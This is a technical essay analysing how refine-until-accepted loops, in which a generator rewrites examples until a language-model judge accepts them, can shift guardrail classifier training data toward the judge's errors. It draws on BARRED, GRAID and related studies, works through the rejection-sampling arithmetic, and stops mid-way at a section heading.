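# Refine-until-accepted training data: do classifiers learn the policy or the judge's errors?

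## How a refine-until-accepted loop makes training data

A policy classifier is a machine-learning model that reads a text and decides whether it violates a written rule, called the policy. A policy can be as short as a sentence: a bank's chatbot must not give financial advice, a travel assistant must not help minors buy alcohol, a game forum does not allow posts about cheating. Companies run these classifiers, also called guardrails, on the messages going into and out of larger AI systems. Because a guardrail checks every message, it has to be fast and cheap to run, so it is often a small model that handles only one policy.

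Classifiers are usually built from examples. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes the traditional method, in which people collect thousands of texts, label each one safe or unsafe, and train the model on the result. The classifier "never actually sees the safety policy", so it infers what counts as unsafe from what the texts labeled unsafe have in common. If the labels are wrong in a consistent way, the classifier can learn the same error.

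A newer alternative is to give a large reasoning model the policy each time it classifies something. The model that OpenAI released with that announcement works this way. But OpenAI concedes that this approach takes more time and computing power, and that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labelled samples can still outperform it, so labelled examples are still in demand.

### Why labelled examples are scarce

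Public datasets exist for general harms such as hate speech, but mostly not for an organisation's own rules. *Granite.Trust Policy Tools* (Baracaldo, Mello and colleagues, 2026), which describes a set of tools from IBM, gives the example of a company's policy on how its chatbot talks about competitors, for which a matching dataset is hard or impossible to find. Even for child safety, a widely shared concern, the paper points to a public dataset with fewer than ten relevant samples.

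A company could label its own traffic, but violations are rare there. *Fence* (Lakara, Shi and Silavong, 2026), a guardrail project at JPMorgan, names the lack of violating samples and the price of human annotation among the main obstacles to training small guardrails. If one message in ten thousand breaks the rule, an annotator who reads a million messages finds a hundred violations, most of them probably obvious. Annotators also sometimes disagree. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (2026) describes policies ambiguous enough that both people and automated systems apply them inconsistently, which is why the company relies on highly trained, expensive specialists for its reference labels.

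Having a language model write the examples is therefore appealing, and it is already an ordinary product feature. Optimizely's *Create and train an input guardrail*, a help page for marketing software, describes how a customer types a rule in plain language, such as a ban on discussing competitors. The system splits the rule into at most five smaller policies, generates messages labelled "Blocked" or "Allowed", and trains a classifier on them in several minutes.

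The weak point is the label, because an example that a language model writes on request gets the label the request asked for (the target label), even if the text doesn't fit it. A model asked for a compliant message that comes close to breaking the rule may overshoot and write one that breaks it. Baracaldo and colleagues warn that a model asked for "unsafe" examples produces text that reflects its own safety training rather than the policy, and for some risks the open models they used had trouble writing violating text. Harmless text then enters the training data labeled as a violation.

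The remedy is to add a judge, a second model (or a panel of them) that checks whether each example's target label is right. The model that writes the examples is the generator. The simplest setup discards the examples the judge rejects. In a refine-until-accepted loop, the generator instead rewrites each rejected example using the judge's objections. Each such pass is a revision round. The examples the judge accepts form the accepted set, on which the developer trains the classifier.

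A judge makes a false acceptance when it accepts an example whose target label is wrong under the policy, and a false rejection when it rejects one whose target label is right.

### BARRED, step by step

*BARRED* (Mazza and Levi, 2026) gives an unusually complete description of such a loop, including the prompts. Mazza and Levi both work at Plurai, which sells guardrails, and Product Hunt's *Plurai* listing advertises the product as "Built on published research (BARRED)". They therefore have a commercial interest in the method looking good, but they have released the code and datasets, so outsiders can check their work.

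The loop starts with the text of the policy and a few unlabelled samples that show what the inputs look like. Mazza and Levi used ten to thirty samples per task. GPT-5-mini, a mid-sized OpenAI model, plans, writes and judges the examples. The loop runs until it has 1,000 accepted examples for the task. One of the four tasks was a customer-service rule that reads "Never disclose the GPS coordinate locations of individual employees."

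The model first lists the dimensions of the policy, which are the ways texts can differ that matter to the rule. For each dimension it then lists concrete values, which the paper calls instantiations, each with a guess at its probability. Asking language models for a range of possibilities instead of one answer is a known way to counter their tendency to repeat the same typical case. For the GPS rule, one instantiation covers coordinates that refer to landmarks or general locations not linked to any staff member.

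Then the algorithm draws one dimension, one instantiation and one label at random, with equal chances, so the label is chosen before any text exists. In the GPS example, the label was "compliant".

Next the generator writes a draft and gives reasons for the label. The draft must fit the instantiation, deserve the target label, and be a hard case near the line between compliance and violation. In this example, the target label was "compliant". The generator wrote a chat about a broken washing machine in which the user asks where the nearest technicians are and the agent gives the names and exact coordinates of three of them, which plainly violates the policy.

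A debate follows. One model acts as advocate. It argues for the target label using the generator's reasons, and it never changes its position, whatever anyone replies. Two judges decide. The prompt for one of them favours recall, which means catching every case where the criterion might apply, while the prompt for the other demands a strict reading. In the first round each judge's prompt contains only the text and the criterion. If the two do not both arrive at the target label, there is a second round, in which each judge also reads the other participants' answers and may revise its own. With y for the target label, the rule of acceptance is:

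accept if, after round 1 or after round 2, judge 1 = y and judge 2 = y

A chat is rejected if the judges split or both vote for the other label. Both judges called the washing-machine chat a violation in both rounds, so it failed.

The generator then receives the failed text and the judges' arguments, and tries again with the same dimension, instantiation and target label. In the new version, the agent declines to reveal where individual technicians are but offers the coordinates of two service centres. This is a better training example than a flat refusal because it contains coordinates and still respects the rule. The new text then goes through the debate. The cycle ends when the judges accept the example or when it reaches a maximum number of attempts, in which case the algorithm discards it and draws again. Mazza and Levi do not give that maximum, although it determines how many times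 the generator can revise an example against the same two judges.

Mazza and Levi traced 1,350 debates for a task in which the classifier checks whether an AI agent's plan follows its instructions. In more than 30 percent of them, the judges did not immediately agree with the target label. Instead, they disagreed, one persuaded the other, or both settled on the opposite label.

BARRED keeps the target label fixed. When both judges say that a text labelled compliant is violating, BARRED changes the text rather than flipping the label. The judges' opinion therefore affects the wording of the training data.

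The revision prompt contains the policy, a statement that the previous attempt failed because the debaters could not agree on the target label, and a request for a text that gets that label. The generator therefore has both the policy and the objections to guide it. These agree as long as the judges read the policy correctly, but if the judges misread it, their verdict alone still determines which texts are accepted.

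The debate also puts extra pressure on a judge who is outnumbered. In one example from a task on health advice, the generator wrote a factual answer about vaccine adjuvants, the ingredients that strengthen the immune response, with the label "no health advice". One judge called it advice, based on what it described as a lenient reading of borderline cases. In the second round that judge changed its verdict, citing the disagreement of both other agents. One of those two was the advocate, which would have disagreed no matter what the text contained. The outcome looks right in this case, but a lone judge who was correct would have faced the same two-to-one majority.

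### GRAID and other versions of the loop

*GRAID* (Rad, Purpura and colleagues, 2025), from the bank Capital One, used this pattern before BARRED. It starts with harmful prompts already labeled in public datasets and sorted into four categories, including illegal activities and toxic language. The first stage produces near variants of these prompts. In the second stage, which is the loop, a generator rewrites each text using a menu of transformations: swapping in synonyms, adding grammatical mistakes, changing the tone and padding it with irrelevant information.

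An evaluator model then scores the result from 0 to 100 on whether the original label still applies and on whether the generator carried out a transformation, and both scores must be at least 90. A separate check relies on an embedding model, which turns texts into lists of numbers so that similar texts get similar numbers, rather than on the evaluator's judgement. It compares the new text with its seed, and the similarity must be no higher than 0.85. If any check fails, the generator gets a regeneration instruction and tries again, for up to five evaluation cycles. Mixtral-8x7B served as both generator and evaluator, and was chosen mainly because it refuses to write harmful text less often than other models do.

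GRAID's evaluator has an easier task than BARRED's judges. It compares the rewrite with the labelled seed text and checks whether the label still applies, while BARRED's judges must work from the criterion alone, without a labelled text for comparison. But GRAID's similarity check pushes each text away from its seed without regard to the policy, and the further a text moves, the more its label depends on the evaluator's judgment. Rad and colleagues list dependence on the evaluator's capabilities and possible biases as a limitation.

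*AdaGuard* (Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026), a later Capital One project under the same lead author, still uses this design. It accepts a generated policy description once the evaluator gives it at least 4 out of 5 on every criterion. Otherwise, it regenerates the description from the evaluator's feedback, by default for up to two cycles. The evaluator also screens the reasoning behind verdicts, while the texts to be classified come from public datasets.

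The pattern also appears outside safety. *Benchmarking and Standardization of Evaluation Protocols* (Amiruddin, NeurIPS 2025) presents a nine-layer gatekeeper for making test questions and answers for language models. The layers cover criteria such as format, factuality and tone. When an item fails a layer, the judge gives instructions for repairing it, and the item is accepted only after it passes all nine.

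### To label, to filter, to steer

"We used an LLM judge" can describe quite different procedures, and a judge's mistakes do different damage in each.

A judge can be used to label existing items. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) describes how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content that violates a policy. Pinterest samples items that users saw and has a language model, prompted with the policy, label them. If the model makes a mistake, a real item gets the wrong label, but the item itself doesn't change.

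A judge can also filter texts without sending any back for repair. The pipeline of Baracaldo and colleagues generates prompts meant to violate a given policy, removes near-duplicates, and keeps only those that a guardrail model called Granite Guardian rates as unsafe under that policy. It then writes a safe reply to each remaining prompt and filters the replies in the same way. The judge's mistakes affect which texts are kept, and if it always misjudges the same kind of text, that kind will be missing from the data or mislabeled. But the generator writes every text without feedback from the judge.

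That last protection is gone when a judge steers revision, because its reasons become part of the instructions for the next draft and so influence the wording of the data. BARRED and GRAID both steer and filter, since they also discard examples that never pass, so findings about filters partly apply to them.

The effect of steering also depends on what the feedback addresses. In Fence, a critic model tries to tell generated messages from real ones, and its reasons are used to improve the generator's prompt. The critic doesn't judge whether a message violates the policy, so its feedback can make the data more realistic without making the labels more accurate. Lakara and colleagues froze the critic's prompt because, when it adapted along with the generator's, the critic gradually began sorting safe messages from harmful ones instead of real from synthetic. The two distinctions coincided in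 their data, since every real message was harmless and every synthetic one was a violation.

### Three boundaries and three claims

A company might adopt a rule that its chatbot must not give health advice. "Put a warm compress on the eye twice a day" violates this rule, while "Conjunctivitis is an infection of the membrane that covers the white of the eye" does not. The policy boundary is the line between violating and compliant text as the policy defines it, and it lies somewhere between those two sentences.

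One of BARRED's examples falls in that gap. The generator wrote an answer about infectious conjunctivitis, saying that the bacterial type causes thick discharge and the viral type causes watery discharge. The target label was "not health advice". One judge agreed with the label, but the other objected in both rounds, arguing that such information can influence health decisions. The generator's next version still named the types but left out the symptoms.

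Suppose the people who wrote the rule count symptom lists as information, and therefore as compliant. Then the judge rejected a compliant example. The policy boundary lies between symptom lists and recommendations, but the judge boundary, where the judge draws the line, lies between bare definitions and symptom lists. It is still unknown where the trained classifier will draw its line, called the learned boundary. The revised example teaches the classifier that a bare definition is compliant, but not how to label symptom lists.

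A single case like this does no harm, but it matters if the judge makes the same call every time. That would be a judge quirk, a consistent error in one direction rather than random noise. BARRED's judges are designed to lean, one towards finding the criterion met and the other towards a strict reading. Because their decision must be unanimous, either one can block an example.

Careful readers could also disagree about symptom lists, and the people who wrote the rule may never have considered them. The policy boundary is therefore partly an idealisation. In practice, researchers approximate it with human labels, which are least reliable where the boundary is hardest to place.

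For a text x, let P(x) be the correct label under the policy, J(x) the judge's final verdict and C(x) the trained classifier's answer. An example enters the accepted set only if its target label equals J(x). Agreement between the judge and the accepted labels is therefore 100 percent by construction, so it is not evidence of the labels' quality.

The worry about these loops breaks down into three claims, and evidence for one of them is not evidence for the others.

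1. The accepted data drift toward the judge. This can happen through wrong labels, when the target label equals J(x) but not P(x). It can also happen with every label correct, if texts on which the judge errs get rewritten into something easier, as the symptom list did.
2. The classifier inherits the drift. On texts where J(x) and P(x) differ, C(x) would have to side with the judge more often than it would have after training on data without the drift. This does not follow automatically. Random errors can cancel out over a thousand examples, and a pretrained model brings its own understanding of words like "advice". The type of classifier probably matters too. BARRED's classifiers are language models that get the same classification prompt as the untrained models in the comparison, policy included, whereas GRAID trains small text encoders that learn the categories from labelled examples.
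3. The result is worse than the available alternatives. A developer could filter without revising, pay for a few hundred human labels, or run the judge itself on live traffic. A classifier might inherit some of its judge's errors and still be the best of these options. On the human-labelled tests for BARRED's four tasks, the best of its classifiers matched or beat GPT-5-mini, the model that had judged its training data.

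## What is lost when rejected examples are thrown away

The simplest alternative to revising a rejected example is to discard it and ask the generator for a new one. The prompt has the same policy and target label as before, and includes neither the failed text nor the judge's reasons. This is called rejection sampling. It is a good baseline for evaluating revision because simple arithmetic predicts its effect on the data, even when the judge is wrong.

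### The accepted distribution

Take a single prompt. Let g(x) be the probability that the generator writes text x in response, and a(x) the probability that the judge accepts x. The chance that a draft is x and also passes is g(x) times a(x). Adding up this product over all possible texts gives s, the share of drafts that pass. Among the accepted texts, x has the probability

accepted(x) = g(x) · a(x) / s

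The accepted distribution is therefore proportional to the generator's distribution times the judge's acceptance probability.

Suppose a generator keeps writing independent drafts until the judge accepts one. Let g(x) be the probability that a draft is text x, a(x) the probability that the judge accepts x, and s the overall probability that a draft passes. For x to be accepted on the k-th try, k − 1 drafts must fail first, so the probability is (1 − s)^(k−1) · g(x) · a(x). The factor (1 − s)^(k−1) is the same for every text and cancels when the probabilities are normalized, so an example that passed on the ninth try comes from the same distribution as one that passed on the first.

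Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, derives the matching formula for models that solve problems under an imperfect checker. The chance of ending up with a correct answer after at most N drafts is

(share of accepted drafts that are correct) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

More drafts push the second factor towards 1 but don't change the first. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) shows that with unlimited redrafting, the accuracy of the accepted answers converges to the checker's precision, which is the share of accepted answers that are correct.

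All of this assumes that each draft is independent of the ones before it, but revised drafts are not, because each is written in response to the judge's objections to the previous one.

The formula shows that a filter cannot add any kind of text that the generator never writes. It also cannot change the relative frequency of two texts that the judge is equally likely to accept.

Suppose a generator writes 1,000 drafts, of which 700 have the right label under the policy. If the judge accepts 90 percent of the right ones and 10 percent of the wrong ones, 630 right drafts and 30 wrong ones pass. The filter reduces the share of wrong labels from 30 percent to 4.5 percent.

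The judge has also rejected 340 drafts, 70 of which were fine. If the developer wants a full 1,000 examples, the generator can redraft those 340 until they pass. The final set then contains about 45 wrong labels instead of 30, but the share is still 4.5 percent. The whole job takes about 1,515 drafts. (Revising the 340 rejected drafts instead would change the calculation, because the rewritten texts would come from a different distribution.)

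### When right labels are rare

It helps to put the same calculation in terms of odds:

wrong : right among accepted = (wrong : right among drafts) × (acceptance rate of wrong ÷ acceptance rate of right)

In the example, the odds of error improve ninefold, from 3:7 to 1:21, which is plenty when most drafts are right to begin with.

Suppose only 1 percent of drafts in another category deserve their label, perhaps because the generator's safety training steers it away from the text the prompt requests. Suppose also that a stricter judge passes only 5 percent of wrong drafts and still passes 90 percent of right ones. Out of 1,000 drafts, it accepts 9 right ones and about 50 wrong ones. The judge has improved the odds that a draft is right eighteenfold, but about 85 percent of what it accepts is still wrong. If the target label was "violating", the classifier gets a set of mostly harmless texts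 labelled as violations.

These numbers are also invented, but a 1 percent success rate is plausible. In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), a study of repeated sampling, models solved some problems in 1 percent of samples or fewer.

A real dataset mixes easy and hard prompts, and the easy ones fill up first. Suppose a developer wants 900 examples of the ordinary kind and 100 of the hard kind, with the error rates above. The result depends on how many tries each example gets:

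| Tries allowed per example | Accepted examples | Hard ones among them | Wrong labels among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 600 | 6 | 5.3% |
| 5 | 922 | 26 | 6.8% |
| No limit | 1,000 | 100 | 12.6% |

The share of wrong labels among easy cases and among hard cases stays the same however many tries are allowed. The overall share rises with more tries because more hard cases enter the data, and most of their labels are wrong. A developer who gives up early avoids those labels but ends up with almost no hard cases, so changing the number of tries only trades one problem for the other. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) sets out a similar early model, with easy tasks, hard tasks and a checker that sometimes errs.

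*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect in mathematics. Qwen3-8B answered each problem up to eight times, and an automatic checker passed any response whose final answer matched the reference, even if it was a lucky guess or the reasoning was broken. The researchers grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get a passing response. Three mathematics PhDs then graded 100 passing responses from each group, without knowing which group each came from. They judged 28 percent of the responses wrong for problems that took two attempts, 35 percent for three to four attempts, and 49 percent for five to eight. With 100 responses per group, the difference between 28 and 35 percent could be chance, but the rise to 49 is hard to explain that way. Two language models that graded passing responses from the same groups judged far fewer wrong, between 7 and 24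 percent.

Their formula for the error rate, like the one above, does not contain the number of attempts. Changing that number changes which problems get into the data.

In another experiment, Rao and colleagues deliberately made the checker wrong on 20 percent of the problems by replacing the reference answer with "0". The model produced a response matching the false answer in 4.3 percent of cases with two attempts per problem, and in 28.1 percent with sixteen. It had no feedback and no indication that the reference was false, so the rate rose only because it had more attempts. Similarly, if a policy judge has a quirk, even redrafting without feedback will sometimes produce a text that passes only because of that quirk.

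### Which right examples the judge rejects

In the 1,000-draft example, the judge wrongly rejects 70 drafts, a tenth of the right ones. These are probably not a random tenth, because a(x) depends on the text and a judge's errors tend to fall on particular kinds of text. If they were random, the only loss would be the work of replacing them.

Suppose the judge always classifies symptom lists, like the earlier one for conjunctivitis, as health advice, although the policy allows them. Every symptom list labelled "compliant" fails. Redrafting doesn't help, because the text can only pass under that label once it is no longer a symptom list. A symptom list labelled "violating" passes on the first attempt. So where the judge and the policy disagree, the filter removes correctly labelled examples and keeps mislabelled ones.

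This causes drift even without revision. The strength of the effect depends on how often the generator writes such texts, and BARRED prompts the generator for cases close to the boundary, where disagreements are most likely.

*Lightweight Safety Guardrails via Synthetic Data and RL-guided Adversarial Training* (2025) describes a rule for cleaning guardrail data that loses useful examples from the unsafe class. Several language models vote on each example, and the pipeline drops any example labelled "unsafe" that the panel does not recognise as unsafe. This removes harmless texts with a wrong label. It also removes every real violation too subtle for the panel to detect, and a guardrail could have learned from those.

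A judge can also reject good examples because it applies the wrong criterion. *Provenance-Grounded Gating and Adaptive Recovery in Synthetic Post-Training Data Curation* (Bhattacharjee, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) tested judges on 3,507 dialogue responses already labeled as faithful or unfaithful to a source text. Judges that scored general answer quality without seeing the source passed only 14 to 45 percent of the faithful responses. The largest judge passed the fewest. It applied its quality standard more strictly, and that standard had little to do with faithfulness.

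Other examples are lost only because they are difficult. Iyengar reports that Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, solves the average problem in a set of 128 mathematics problems 27 percent of the time. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce a correct solution to 96 percent of them. In practice, ten tries solved 61 percent, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Adding a second model, Gemma-7B, raised success by only 1.6 points. It would have added about 5 if the two models' failures were independent, but models tend to fail on the same problems.

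Some pipelines discard these cases entirely. *From SFT to RL* (2026) describes training data for finding security flaws in code. A teacher model analyses each piece of code eight times, a judge compares the analyses with the known flaw, and the pipeline keeps the piece only if at least one analysis was correct. The labels are probably sound because the judge is given the known flaw, but the student never trains on code that the teacher misreads all eight times.

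A judge can discard a large share of the generated data. In *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026), which builds data for teaching AI agents how much authority to delegate, the judge rejected 1,542 generated task records (35 percent) and kept 2,871. The retained records still cover several fields, from software engineering to business operations, which is somewhat reassuring, but the filter could have removed the unusual cases within each field. The judge agreed with a second model on 91 percent of a sample of 100 records, though both models could make the same mistakes.

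The harm from a false rejection also depends on whether there is another try. Iyengar describes an AI agent for software repair that had one attempt at each bug. Filtering its patches through a language-model checker lowered the share of bugs fixed from 32.5 to 25.1 percent, because the checker rejected patches that worked. Someone building training data can pay for more drafts to replace the lost volume, but the lost variety is harder to recover.

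### The generator's own bias

The other factor in the formula is g(x), the generator's habits, and even a perfect judge would leave much of these in place. Baracaldo and colleagues warned that what a generator treats as "unsafe" comes from its own alignment, and two of their sample policies show how much this can differ from the rule. One covers a place where adults may drink but minors may not, and the other covers a place that prohibits alcohol, where a chatbot may not even recommend a brewery. A generator asked for unsafe replies about alcohol might write mostly about minors getting hold of beer. Those replies violate both policies, so a competent judge would accept them all, and the accepted set for the stricter policy would still contain hardly any brewery recommendations.

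Baracaldo and colleagues compared their policy-aware pipeline with an earlier version that did not use the policy. When the open models had trouble writing violations, the earlier version produced safe texts without any warning. Checking against the policy makes that failure easier to notice but does not supply the missing violations. To get them, the team added more seed examples to the generator's prompt, which changes g(x) itself.

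The new pipeline also filtered out benign samples worded much like malicious requests. Rejecting them was correct, since the pipeline was collecting violations, but throwing them away is a waste for someone training a policy classifier. A harmless text that looks like a violation is a good compliant example, and a developer could relabel it instead of discarding it, provided the judge is right that it's harmless.

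Using a different generator also changes g(x). *Poly-Guard* (2025), a dataset for testing guardrails against platform-specific rules, used less safety-aligned or uncensored models to write the rule-breaking texts, with a prompt that discouraged disclaimers and sanitised rewrites. GRAID used Mixtral for a similar reason.

Filtering can also favour unusual cases. *NaiAD* (2026), a dataset about advertising in chatbot answers, needed texts that do well on one quality and badly on another, but aligned models tend to write texts that do well on everything. The filter therefore accepted only texts whose scores matched the uneven profile the developers had requested, and it threw away drafts that did well on every quality. In terms of the formula, a(x) was low where g(x) was high. However, the model scored its own texts, so a text it rated as uneven might not seem uneven to a reader. The approach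 also requires developers to know in advance which rare cases they want.

### Keeping the hard cases and trying again

Revision addresses this problem by keeping the requested case and replacing only the text. The clearest evidence for it comes from Cheng, Dai and colleagues (2026), whose system CausalSynth (spelled *CasualSynth* in the paper's title) produces texts such as clinical notes from sets of facts.

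A statistical model of the domain first samples the facts, such as a patient's readings and diagnoses. A language model then writes a text that has to contain all of them. A verifier extracts the facts from the text and compares them with the original list. If they don't match, the language model gets a specific correction, for example that it wrote "No fever" when the list required a temperature of 39°C, and tries again with the same facts.

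The pipeline has a correction step because language models drift back to what is usual. Given a person with a high income and low spending, a model may write about a big spender. If the pipeline discarded each failure along with its facts, unusual people would gradually disappear from the data. As before, each set of facts would appear in the accepted data in proportion to its original frequency times the chance that the language model expresses it correctly within the allowed tries.

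Cheng and colleagues tested this on ALARM, a standard model of intensive-care monitoring with 37 variables, and split the cases into typical and atypical by their probability. On the first try, Llama-3.1-70B succeeded on 82 percent of typical cases and 18 percent of atypical ones. Discarding the failures would have lost 34 percent of all cases. With up to ten rounds, success rose to 99 percent on typical cases and 88 percent on atypical ones, and the share of all cases lost fell to 4 percent.

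These rates imply that about a quarter of the cases were atypical. Elsewhere in the paper the share is 6 percent, but a quarter fits the reported distance between the original and accepted distributions much better. Filtering after one try would have cut the atypical cases' share of the accepted data to about 7 percent, and ten rounds brought it back to about 23 percent. The system also logs the cases that still fail after ten rounds, so a user can see which ones are missing from the accepted data.

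The paper does not report ten blind redrafts for comparison, so it does not directly show whether the feedback helps or just the ten tries. But the one-try rates put a ceiling on what blind redrafts could achieve. If every atypical case had the same 18 percent chance of success, ten independent tries would succeed 86 percent of the time. If some cases are harder than others, the true figure is lower, as in the mathematics problems, where the predicted rate was 96 percent and the actual rate was 61. The ceiling in the last column below is calculated from the one-try rates, not measured in an experiment.

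| Model | Atypical cases, one try | Up to ten rounds with feedback | Ten blind tries, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 18% | 88% | 86% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 22% | 89% | 92% |
| Llama-3-8B | 5% | 58% | 40% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 4% | 49% | 34% |

For the two small models, feedback clearly did better than blind retrying could have. For the large models, the table doesn't show whether feedback did better, because the actual result for blind retrying is unknown and the most it could have achieved is about the same as the result with feedback.

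Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared discarding failures with retrying or repairing them, on question-and-answer pairs that models wrote from contracts, biomedical abstracts and Wikipedia articles. One judge checked each answer against its source passage and another scored its quality. With an 8-billion-parameter generator, discarding every failure left 58 percent of the pairs. Up to five blind retries raised this to 72 percent. A third method, which chose a repair according to the type of failure, reached 88 percent. It changed the sampling settings, used a stricter prompt, or had the generator rewrite the answer to fix the weakness the judge had named.

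The researchers had planted faults in about a fifth of the pairs, so they knew some of the right verdicts. The repair method caught 89 percent of these faults, and blind retrying caught 49 percent. These rates don't establish that repair both saves more examples and keeps out more bad ones. If the pipeline had permanently rejected 89 percent of the faulty pairs, at most 82 percent of all pairs could have passed. More than that passed, so some of the pairs it caught must have been accepted after repair. The catch rate doesn't measure whether those pairs were sound by then.

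Recovering many more examples did not by itself produce a better model. When the researchers fine-tuned a model on each version of the data, its answers scored almost the same. For the 8-billion-parameter generator, training on the repaired data led to slightly less word overlap with the reference answers than training on data that had only been filtered. These differences may be noise, and the trained model wrote answers instead of classifying texts.

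### What the verifier knows

CausalSynth's verifier makes mistakes too, and Cheng and colleagues measured how many remain in the accepted data. For facts in free text, the verifier uses a model to score whether the text implies the required fact, and passes the text if the score exceeds a threshold. At a threshold of 0.70, 8.2 percent of accepted texts contained a factual error that human annotators found and the verifier had missed. The share fell steadily as the threshold rose, to 1.8 percent at the default of 0.85 and 0.8 percent at 0.95.

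Tightening the verifier lowered its recall, the share of correct texts that it recognises as correct, from 99 percent at the loosest setting to 78 percent at the tightest. A plain filter would only discard the wrongly rejected texts, but this system sends them back for rewriting, with a complaint about an error that isn't there. Overall factual accuracy fell from 99.1 percent at the default threshold to 94.3 percent at the strictest one, which the researchers attribute to these needless rewrites.

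Even so, this is about the best case for revising, because the verifier has the list of facts the note should contain. If it requires a temperature of 39°C, that is the correct temperature, and revising the note to include it makes the note more accurate. The verifier can still misread the note, but only its reading can be wrong, since the facts it checks against are given.

A policy judge has no such list. It is given a rule like "do not give health advice" and a text about conjunctivitis, and it must decide whether naming the symptoms counts as advice. When it rejects a text, the generator has no way to distinguish a real violation from a judge's error, so it revises the text in both cases.

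## What revision adds when the judge is wrong

In a refine-until-accepted loop, the generator is given the judge's objection to its last draft. If the judge wrongly rejects a symptom list on the grounds that listing symptoms amounts to health advice, the next draft will probably contain no symptoms, even though the policy allows them. When the developer asks for a fresh draft instead, the generator gets no information about why the last one was rejected.

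### How an objection moves the generator

With g(x) as the probability that the generator writes text x from the original prompt, the two methods draw their next text from different distributions:

redrafting: g(x)

revision: g(x | failed text, objections)

The judge's acceptance rate, s, limits how much redrafting can shift the data. The accepted distribution is g(x) · a(x) / s, and a(x) is never more than 1, so no text can be more than 1/s times as common among accepted examples as among drafts. In the earlier example the judge passed 66 percent of drafts, which makes the limit about 1.5. A text that the generator writes once in 10,000 drafts would therefore appear at most about 1.5 times in 10,000 accepted examples, even if the judge always accepts it.

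Revision has no such limit, because the same text may become a likely output once the objection is in the generator's prompt. *Evaluating Judges as Evaluators* (2025), a benchmark for language-model judges, draws the same distinction. A judge that ranks finished outputs reweighs what the generator produces, while a judge whose critique goes back to the generator changes it directly. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares several ways of optimising a language model against a score. Selection can only return something the generator has already sampled, but a one-line instruction can change the model's behaviour substantially, so capping the prompt's length does not usefully limit how far the outputs move.

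Wahi is discussing prompts that apply to every later input. In BARRED, an objection affects one example, though a judge with a quirk will raise the same objection repeatedly.

This extra reach is also the reason to revise, as with the unusual patients in Cheng and colleagues' data. With a policy judge, though, the generator can just as easily reach texts that the judge wrongly accepts.

### Three outcomes of a revision

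The best outcome is a real repair. The draft didn't deserve its target label, and the rewrite does. BARRED's washing-machine chat is one case.

Mazza and Levi print another example from the task on checking an AI agent's plans. The plan was for counting the edits to Wikipedia's article on photosynthesis, and its target label was "valid". It was meant to be difficult because an end-of-plan tag appeared in the middle as a distraction, as well as at the end where it belonged. The judges voted the plan down because it used an API that was not on the list of available tools. The rewrite uses only listed tools and keeps the distracting tag, so it corrects the example without making it easier.

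A revision can also make a wrong example convincing. For example, a draft labelled "not health advice" might read "Put a warm compress on the eye twice a day." The judge rejects it for being an instruction, so the generator changes it to "Many people with this condition use a warm compress twice a day." If the judge mainly checks for instructions, it will accept the new version. The label is still wrong, because a patient would take the same advice from both sentences, but the error is now less obvious.

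None of the four rewrites that Mazza and Levi print is clearly of this kind, though the photosynthesis plan is debatable. The instructions for that plan also said not to detail individual tool calls, and according to a note under the example, a valid plan refers to tools abstractly. The rewritten plan names specific tools in five of its eight steps, which the first draft did not do. A strict reader could say that the generator fixed the fault the judges had named and introduced one they missed.

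Finally, a revision can make a correctly labeled but contested example easy. A contested example is one near the policy boundary on which careful readers or judges disagree, such as the conjunctivitis answer. Its rewrite kept the label by dropping the symptoms, which were what made the case hard. The new version still technically fits the generator's instructions, which asked for "typical symptoms or affected body parts", because it names the affected body part.

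Someone auditing the labels could catch the disguised advice about compresses but would find nothing wrong with the bare definition of conjunctivitis, because its label is correct.

### The 1,000 drafts under revision

In the running example, the judge accepted 660 drafts, 30 of which had wrong labels. It rejected 340 drafts, 70 with correct labels and 270 with wrong ones. Suppose the developer sends the rejected drafts back for revision instead of replacing them.

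The result depends on what happens to the 270 in each round. Suppose the generator repairs 30 percent of them and the judge accepts the repairs. Another 10 percent are still wrong after the rewrite, but the judge accepts them too. The other 60 percent go on to the next round. These rates are invented, like the earlier ones. For simplicity, the 70 right drafts all pass in the first round and keep their right labels.

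| Revision rounds | Accepted examples | Wrong labels | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 660 | 30 | 4.5% |
| 1 | 838 | 57 | 6.8% |
| 2 | 903 | 73 | 8.1% |
| 3 | 942 | 83 | 8.8% |
| No limit | 1,000 | 98 | 9.8% |

With no limit on rounds, about 68 of the 270 end up accepted and wrong, because 10 of every 40 that leave the loop are wrong. Together with the original 30, that makes about 98 errors. Blind redrafting of the same 340 would have left about 45 errors in the full 1,000.

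To see when revision lowers the error rate, let q be the share of the 270 accepted repairs that are still wrong. The condition is

(30 + 270q) / 1,000 < 30 / 660

which gives q < 0.057. So revision improves on the first pass only if fewer than about 6 percent of the accepted repairs are wrong. If the generator truly repairs 30 percent of the wrong drafts per round, the judge can let through fewer than 2 percent per round that are still wrong.

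Revision can miss that mark even if the judge doesn't become easier to fool. Suppose the judge still accepts 90 percent of right texts and 10 percent of wrong ones, and a third of the rewrites of failed drafts are right. Then about 18 percent of the accepted repairs are wrong, and the final set has about 79 errors. The problem here is the generator, whose rewrites are right much less often than its fresh drafts, 70 percent of which were right. With an unchanged judge, about 65 percent of the rewrites would have to be right for revision to break even.

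When right labels are rare, the comparison reverses and revision does better than redrafting. In the earlier hard category, redrafting left about 85 percent of the accepted labels wrong. If revision repaired 30 percent of the failures per round and let 10 percent through wrong, about 28 percent of the accepted labels would be wrong, which is still bad data.

So the choice between the two methods depends largely on whether revising a failed draft is more likely to produce a correct label than starting over. A developer could save revision for prompts on which fresh drafts keep failing. But on some of those prompts, the judge will have rejected correct drafts.

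The table also omits a possible loss of hard examples, which counting wrong labels can't detect. It treats the 70 wrongly rejected drafts as successes because their labels are right before and after revision. But if the judge rejected them because they were contested, the generator has probably rewritten them into easier texts.

### BARRED's repeated-message example

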